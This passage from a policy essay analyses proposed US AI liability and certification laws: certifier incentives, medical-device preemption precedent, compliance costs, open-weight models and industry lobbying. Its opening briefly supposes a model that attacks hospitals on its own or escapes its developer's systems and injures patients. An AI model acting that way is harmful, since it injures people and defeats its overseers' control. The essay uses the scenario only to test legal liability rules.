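Ana would recover nothing under Ball's plan unless she could prove gross negligence or worse, and nothing under the first version of SB 813 unless she could prove intentional misconduct. SB 3444 would not affect her claim, because a criminal directed the attack and it injured too few people. But if a model had attacked hospitals by itself and seriously injured 100 patients, SB 3444 could have barred all their claims. Ball's plan would let those patients sue if the model had escaped from the developer's own systems.

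Victims can still be compensated when developers have immunity. Ball points out that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, while the federal vaccine injury programme delivers an estimated 85 per cent. But a tax on vaccines finances that programme's fund, and Ball's plan has no fund. A levy of $300 million a year on certified developers would compensate all 100 patients in the example. It would give a developer a reason to buy the filter only if doing so reduced the levy.

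### Whether certifiers would relax their standards

If certification brings full immunity from lawsuits, the public depends on the certifier to require the filter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. The people harmed by a lax standard would have no say in choosing the certifier.

Ball's main answer is that a developer would avoid a lenient certifier for fear of losing its protection. Suppose Companies A and B used the same certifier. If B's badly supervised model caused a disaster, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and A would lose its protection too. Both companies would therefore want a certifier that supervised its other clients properly.

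Whether this works depends on a detail that Ball does not settle. Suppose a strict certifier requires the filter, which costs $100 million a year, and a lenient one does not. If the commission closes the lenient certifier, its clients need six months to get a certificate elsewhere. A developer without the filter would expect to pay about $90 million in damages for harm during those months. That is less than the filter costs, so the developer would choose a lenient certifier even if it expected the commission to close its certifier every year.

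Revocation becomes a much stronger threat if it also lets people sue over harm from earlier years. Exposure to claims for harm in the previous three years would cost the developer about $630 million, and the strict certifier would then be the better choice if the annual chance of revocation were above 16 per cent. The first version of SB 813 would have ruled out such claims, because protection depended only on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened.

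The commission would also have to be willing to revoke a certifier's authority. If one body had certified three of the five leading developers, closing it would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Developers might be safer from revocation if they all chose the same lenient body. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. If the commission could also fine certifiers or suspend their right to take new clients, it would have penalties it could use more often.

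Company A would also struggle to monitor Company B, because they are rivals and the certifier would have to keep each one's safety tests confidential from the other. Company A might not learn that Company B's audits were lax until after the disaster.

Ball's other answer is reputation. Developers want to sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses, which might prefer a supplier with a respected certificate. That incentive should work fairly well for risks to those customers, such as a model that leaks their data. It does less for Ana, who never bought anything from the developer. A bank choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay more because a certifier has made it harder for criminals to attack a hospital.

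A stronger remedy would be for the commission to assign certifiers at random and pay them from a central pool, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. But Ball wants developers to choose their certifiers because he expects competition to keep costs down and produce better inspection methods. Random assignment would remove much of that competition, but it would also remove the pressure on certifiers to be lenient, and this tradeoff seems worthwhile if the certificate gives immunity.

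### What happened with medical devices

American law already makes a similar trade for the riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators. Their makers must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and a 1976 law stops states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones.

Charles Riegel sued Medtronic over a balloon catheter that burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against an approved design would amount to a state requirement different from the FDA's, so the 1976 law barred his claims. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

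The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). To sell the pacemaker part in that case, Medtronic had only needed to show that the part was substantially equivalent to an existing device. The FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full approval. The Court let the patient's claims proceed, largely because the shorter review had not established that the device was safe.

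The same distinction would make sense for AI. A certifier that spends months inside a company might justify some protection from lawsuits, but the two documents required by SB 3444 would not. Even the longer FDA review differs from Ball's plan, because manufacturers cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

Full approval still leaves gaps when products change. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, counted 77 original approvals between 1979 and 2012 and 5,829 later supplements. Through one of these supplements, the FDA approved a thinner defibrillator wire, the Sprint Fidelis, in 2004. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the wires worldwide by the time Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007 because they could fracture. A fractured wire could give a patient repeated needless shocks or fail to deliver a necessary one.

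Federal courts relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' lawsuits. Medtronic still agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle claims, but patients had to bargain from a weak position. The case shows that patients bear much of the loss when an approved product turns out to be dangerous, though one faulty product does not prove that immunity made Medtronic careless.

AI models change much faster than defibrillators. Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so an annual audit could miss some 50 updates. He prefers to certify the company, on the theory that a well-run company will make its updates safely. McNerney's 2025 amendments would instead have certified particular models, so any significant update would have required a new certificate. If a certificate gives immunity, certifying models is safer because it ties the protection to something the certifier has tested.

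### Whether developers would volunteer

The opposite worry is that nobody would apply for a certificate that offered no protection. An audit costs money, takes senior engineers' time and may produce a damaging report. Under SB 813 as enacted, an audit is relevant in court whatever it finds, so a victim's lawyers could use an unfavourable one. Medical devices are a poor guide to whether developers would apply, because device makers need approval whether or not it protects them from lawsuits.

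Recent events suggest that some developers would volunteer. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data without a promise of immunity, and six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed mandatory audits in Illinois. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that the law should require testing by a qualified third party and block unsafe models.

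This evidence is limited because the companies that signed the accord were under pressure from the White House and agreed before anyone had set the minimum standards. Companies that expect to do well in an audit are also more likely to ask for one, so the developers that most need inspection would probably stay away.

Immunity would attract some developers for the wrong reason. It is worth most to those whose models are most likely to cause expensive harm, and they would also gain most from a lenient certifier. Immunity also does not guarantee industry support. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 813 when it still offered near-total protection, partly because they feared that the certifiers would leave out the industry's views.

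A legislature can avoid the problem by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has, because it then doesn't need to offer developers immunity in exchange for their cooperation. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require verification without protecting developers from lawsuits. However, a compulsory scheme would need enough auditors by a fixed date, and finding them may be difficult. California's main technology trade groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent" when they opposed a related bill. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

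A state that prefers a voluntary scheme could offer developers a strong presumption of care instead of immunity. This would help protect a careful developer from a jury that wrongly thought it careless, and the developer in the earlier example would still have good reason to buy the filter. California has offered less than a strong presumption. It may not designate its first verifiers until 2028. The number of developers that then hire them will be the best evidence yet of whether companies will pay for a certificate that does not stop anyone from suing them.

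## Effects on competition, open models and location

A certificate, whether mandatory or voluntary, takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If audits, paperwork and staff cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Certification and liability could also hold back small developers by making them wait longer for an assessor, exposing them to lawsuits they cannot insure against, and raising what they pay for computing if they have no data centres of their own.

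### Fixed costs

The $10 million is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* describes asking language models how many hours a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. One machine-generated answer, the *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, put it at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, which would cost about half a million dollars at $200 an hour. That is weak evidence, but official estimates may be no better. For a California rule on risk assessments, the state expected 120 hours of work in the first year and the models expected 400 to 580, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*

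Laws that mainly require disclosure therefore probably cost much less than $10 million a year. Continuous verification under the FRONTIER Act could cost about $10 million a year, since a verifier that assigned 20 people to one client at $300,000 each would charge at least $6 million. Newcomers would also have more to do than established developers. A California Senate press release describes SB 53 as putting into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so those companies had much of the paperwork ready.

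The best evidence on who bears such costs comes from accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor check their internal financial controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied the early costs in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006). Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. But small companies were already paying more. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* uses the same data and gives earlier figures of 64 cents and 7 cents. The ratio hardly changed, but fees rose by 50 cents per $100 of revenue for small companies and 6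 cents for large ones.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies that grew too big for their exemption from the outside check. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost it, and then roughly levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all public companies. Costs can also rise even when the rule stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, although the auditing standard dates from 2007.

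The general pattern should hold for AI, but the percentages will not, because frontier developers spend heavily before they earn revenue. A company could enter the FRONTIER Act's middle tier with little more than $50 million of revenue over three years. Compliance at $10 million a year would take 60 per cent of that revenue, but only 3 per cent of the $1 billion or more that the company must have spent on AI to qualify. The share of spending is the better guide, since investors are paying for both the compliance and the AI. A fixed cost of this size is unlikely to bankrupt a company that can afford a frontier training run. It would matter much more under ControlAI's licence, which covers models that cost about $14 million to train.

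Size tiers spare small companies most of this cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's targets small developers, and that New York's also exempts universities doing academic research. A legislature could charge the remaining companies fees in proportion to their spending. Suppose ten developers together spend $200 billion a year on AI and assessing them all costs $100 million. A fee of 0.05 per cent of spending would cover the assessments. A developer that spends $1 billion would pay $500,000, and one that spends $50 billion would pay $25 million. Public assessors could instead work free of charge, but under either approach developers would still pay for their own staff's work on the assessments. GAO's analysis of a 2013 survey suggests that auditors' fees were only about half the cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley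 checks.

#### Whether tiers discourage growth

A company that crosses into a higher tier takes on all of that tier's duties at once, so it may prefer to stay just below the threshold. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, looked for this behaviour at the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold of $75 million in shares held by outsiders. Using the distribution of companies further from the threshold, he estimated that companies just below it would otherwise have filed 1,121 annual reports between 2003 and 2015. They filed 151 more. Nearly all the excess came before 2010, and he concludes that the result casts doubt on claims of a large burden. But some companies did harm themselves to stay small. He cites research showing that companies below the threshold cut investment and paid more out to shareholders.

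Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, applied the same general method to three thresholds, with less reassuring results. They estimate that each rule cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of their market value. The two studies can both be right about the bunching, because the compliance cost it implies depends on how hard it is to stay small. If staying below the threshold is expensive, there may be little bunching even when compliance costs are large. Even so, Ewens and colleagues find that regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies.

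Neither percentage can be applied directly to AI. For a developer worth $20 billion, 1.8 per cent would be $360 million, far more than any audit is likely to cost. A fast-growing developer would also gain little by keeping its AI spending just under $10 billion over three years to avoid hiring a verifier, since it would have to stop growing. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations with little loss in the model's ability. Any bunching will therefore probably appear just below the compute threshold, although the duties that begin at that threshold are the lightest.

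A start-up near the top tier could also respond by selling itself to a company that already has a verifier. The buyer would spend little extra on oversight, so the jump in compliance costs at the threshold gives both companies a small reason to merge. The FRONTIER Act makes the jump sharper by giving a newly large developer as little as 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A longer phase-in, with fees charged only on spending above the threshold, would make the increase more gradual.

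Exemptions also carry risks. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 4 per cent of young companies excused from the outside check had to make material corrections to their accounts each year, compared with 1.5 per cent of the largest companies. Young companies make more mistakes anyway, so the exemption doesn't explain the whole difference. A mistake by an exempt AI developer could harm many people besides its investors.

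### Waiting for an assessor

Delay can cost far more than the assessment itself. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year and waits six months for permission to release its model spends $500 million during the wait, 50 times a $10 million assessment fee. Google can cover its spending during such a delay with profits from its search engine. Amuse on X, a conservative commentary newsletter, argued in September 2026 that a shortage of assessors can have the same effect as a ban.

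The newsletter aimed that criticism at the FRONTIER Act, but it fits a licence better. The Act lets a developer release a model without a favourable opinion, and requires it to hire a verifier only when a verifier has room for another client. The shortage could still affect smaller developers indirectly. If the country had 100 qualified assessors and each of the five largest developers kept 20 of them busy all year, none would be left for the middle tier's annual audits, or for a start-up that wanted a certificate to show its customers.

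The Act would have GAO report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to becoming one. The first report could take up to a year after enactment, which is late if the shortage starts immediately. *Amuse on X* proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and explain rejections in writing, and that developers be allowed to take evidence from one assessor to the next. These are good ideas regardless of the rest of its argument. Portable evidence would also make it easier for developers to leave a strict assessor for a lenient one, so the new assessor should have to see the previous one's findings.

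The most direct way to shorten the queue would be to have public assessors. A government team could assess any developer that had waited more than, say, 60 days. Exempting small developers would also shorten the queue. A fixed fee would stop rich companies from outbidding poorer ones for early appointments, but if the fee were too low, fewer people would train as assessors.

### Liability that only large companies can carry

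Lawsuits affect small developers differently from large ones because a company cannot lose more than it has. Under strict liability, a developer with $200 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in harm expects to pay $500 million, or 0.25 per cent of its assets. A start-up with $100 million in assets and the same risk expects to pay only $1 million, though that is 1 per cent of its assets. The start-up bears the heavier burden for its size but pays a tiny fraction of the harm it risks, so in one sense the law subsidises it.

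Compulsory insurance would end the implicit subsidy a start-up gets from not having to cover losses larger than its assets, but it would probably also put the start-up out of business. A fair premium for $50 billion of cover is $500 million, five times the assets of a start-up that owns $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. That seems right for losses in the tens of billions, so they could pay such premiums or carry the risk themselves.

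A lower insurance requirement for small companies would keep them in business, but the danger a model poses doesn't depend on its owner's wealth. It would be better to base the required cover on what the model can do. Most start-ups' models could cause only modest harm, so they would need only modest cover. For the few small companies with very dangerous models, the government could insure the risk that private insurers won't, and charge a fee based on a public assessor's estimate of that risk. If a company could not pay the fee, the public would have to decide whether the competition it provided was worth the uninsured risk.

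#### The effect of the EU's data protection law

Customers' fear of legal trouble can also drive business towards large suppliers. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, video and visitor statistics. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

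A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining most. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. In advertising, the area that regulators criticised most, concentration rose by 25 per cent at first and was still 6 per cent higher in December. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law affected websites worldwide, so they trust the sudden change in the first week more than the later figures. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, which may be why websites went back to using more suppliers.

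A hospital choosing an AI supplier might reason as those websites did and pick the company whose certificate and finances look safest. But the GDPR applied to suppliers of every size, whereas frontier rules exempt small developers. Customers of exempt developers would have no new legal duty to worry about, though they might come to treat the lack of a certificate as a warning. A cheap voluntary certificate for smaller developers would reduce that risk. The study's 17 per cent figure can't be used to forecast the effect on a market with perhaps a dozen leading companies, because a single merger there would change concentration more than any compliance requirement.

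### Scarce certified computing

If developers had to train in certified data centres and few sites had passed, the owners of those sites would have an advantage. Suppose the shortage raised the rent of an H100 from $2 to $3 an hour. A developer that rents its chips would then pay $208 million for a training run of 10^26 operations, instead of $139 million. A company with its own certified site would avoid the increase, and could rent out its spare chips at the higher price or refuse to rent them to a rival.

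Strict security makes this worse, because the SL5 draft would require separate networks for training and for sales to the public. A company with twenty sites can set one aside, but a company that rents part of one building may have to rent space elsewhere.

Public inspectors would help by certifying more sites sooner, and a high threshold would let most training runs use ordinary data centres. Cutting the inspection fee would do little, because the shortage is of buildings. Legislators could instead require certified operators to offer some of their capacity to outsiders on the same terms as their own developers. Competition authorities have long experience with such duties and have found them hard to police.

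Regulation would not be the main cause of market concentration. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that TSMC has a near-monopoly on making advanced chips, and that ASML has an even firmer hold on the extreme ultraviolet technology chipmakers need to print them. Anyone who compares market shares before and after a certification law will have to separate the law's effect from that of TSMC's and ASML's dominance.

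### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer cannot recall the copies, and Ball notes that it often cannot monitor how people use them. Liability is therefore a heavier burden for this developer than for one that keeps its weights private. Suppose a flaw lets criminals do $10 million of damage a month. A developer that runs the model on its own servers finds and fixes the flaw after three months, which limits the damage to $30 million. A developer that published the weights can release a corrected version, but the criminals will keep using the old one. Over five years, the period in the ARCH bill's clause on open weights, the damage comes to $600 million. Victims would find it harder to trace harm to a downloaded copy, but even if they traced only a fifth of the damage, the developer would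 owe $120 million.

One view is that a developer that publishes a model's weights should be liable for the resulting harm, because it knows that release is irreversible and chooses it anyway. Otherwise the victims would bear the losses, and a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. Liability would also encourage a sensible compromise, in which the developer offers the model through its own servers for some months and publishes the weights once the worst flaws have been found.

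Open models are among the main competitors to closed ones. A hospital that can run a free model on its own machines doesn't have to accept whatever price a closed developer sets. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is strongest for open models, because a developer that gives its model away collects very little of the benefit. Under strict liability, it might withhold the weights even if releasing them would do far more good than harm.

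The second argument is persuasive for ordinary harms but much less so for catastrophes, because savings on software don't justify a serious chance of an epidemic. A developer can do little to prevent one after it publishes a model, so a demanding test before release suits open models better than the threat of damages years later. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, goes some way towards this. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and its cybersecurity duty covers only weights that are not public. The Secretary could order a developer to stop distributing a model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

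SB 1047, an earlier and harsher California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Opponents said the bill would endanger open-source software and start-ups, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They had a point about the shutdown rule, because developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. CSIS found no such rule in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, but Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act could revive the problem in Congress. *SB 53 FAQs*, which covers an earlier draft of California's SB 53, explains that large open developers have the same duties as closed ones, but that the incident-response rules are flexible enough for them to meet.

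### Relocation and China

Companies often warn that they will move. Google told California's legislators that SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters, and more than 130 start-up founders warned in a letter that the bill could kill the state's technology industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight.

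Developers cannot avoid a rule by moving their offices if it applies wherever they sell. New York's act covers frontier models that people develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a developer would also have to give up its New York customers to avoid it. Whether it would do so depends on how many it has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that developers might abandon Britain if it imposed requirements they did not already meet, but predicts that they would adapt to the much larger EU. By that reasoning, a federal law would drive out almost nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since California's SB 53 took effect in January, but SB 53 is a mild law, so this tells us little about how they would respond to strict liability.

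A data centre certificate applies to a particular building, so a company could avoid certification by putting its next data centre in another country. The fee alone would not justify the move. A site with 100,000 H100s earns about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per GPU-hour, so a $10 million fee would be 0.6 per cent of its annual revenue. A delay of several months or a ban on certain training runs might justify it. The US government has some control over such moves through its chip export licences.

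The rivalry with China makes any delay more contentious. The United States has a wide lead in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares individual sites rather than national capacity, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The gap between models is much narrower. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by Sebastian Raschka, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, tops one independent index of open-weight models.

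When a lead is measured in months, the timing of inspections matters a great deal. If the lead were six months and every developer had to wait three months before training, half the lead could be lost. A three-month wait before release would reduce sales but slow research much less, because the developer could use the finished model internally and start on the next one. Security certification may even protect the lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once.

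An American court could order the Chinese developer Moonshot to pay for a catastrophe but would struggle to collect the money, and under the ARCH bill an American company that merely hosted Moonshot's model would owe nothing. The bill could therefore discourage American open models while leaving Americans free to use Chinese ones, with nobody to pay for any harm they did. American open models already trail Chinese ones. When Amazon released its open model Ergo on 1 December as an alternative to them, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. A legislature could close the liability gap for commercial hosts by making them liable when a court cannot reach the developer, as the AI LEAD Act would do for companies that use an AI system, but it could do nothing about people who download the model themselves.

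### Whether large developers want the rules

Critics often say that large developers favour regulation because it keeps rivals out. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. According to *Amuse on X*, Vice-President Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had earlier made the same criticism of SB 1047. It replies that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill and that many opposed it.

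The table combines the positions reported in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* with the record on Illinois. Both pieces were written by people who favour regulation, but official documents support some of what they report. For example, the California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

| Bill | In favour | Against | Outcome |
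|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | xAI; Anthropic, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None reported by September 2025 | Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Law, after amendments |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI, at first | Anthropic | Stalled |

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the strictest of the four, though they would probably have welcomed it if strict rules reliably shut out rivals. OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act in 2023 and supported federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic has been more favourable to regulation, but its policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised the RAISE Act.

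Large developers seem to have captured regulation more by lowering their own compliance costs than by raising their competitors'. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from California's SB 53 and, after fierce opposition, from New York's RAISE Act before the bills became law. They also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

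OpenAI and Anthropic both supported compulsory audits in Illinois this year, and OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. The Act's top tier would cover only about five companies, so its heaviest duties would fall on OpenAI and its richest rivals, not on small developers. The risk to competition comes later, when officials write detailed standards with help from the only companies that have experience of meeting them. A newcomer with a different way of making models safe might then fail a test designed around those companies' methods.

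A rule can entrench companies that never asked for it, so its effect on competition matters more than the companies' motives. Google and Facebook gained from the GDPR even while regulators were scrutinising them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in September that a serious framework should reduce the concentration of power. On that basis, legislators could ask OpenAI to support assessment fees proportional to spending. These would cost OpenAI more than a flat fee would, and its smaller rivals less.
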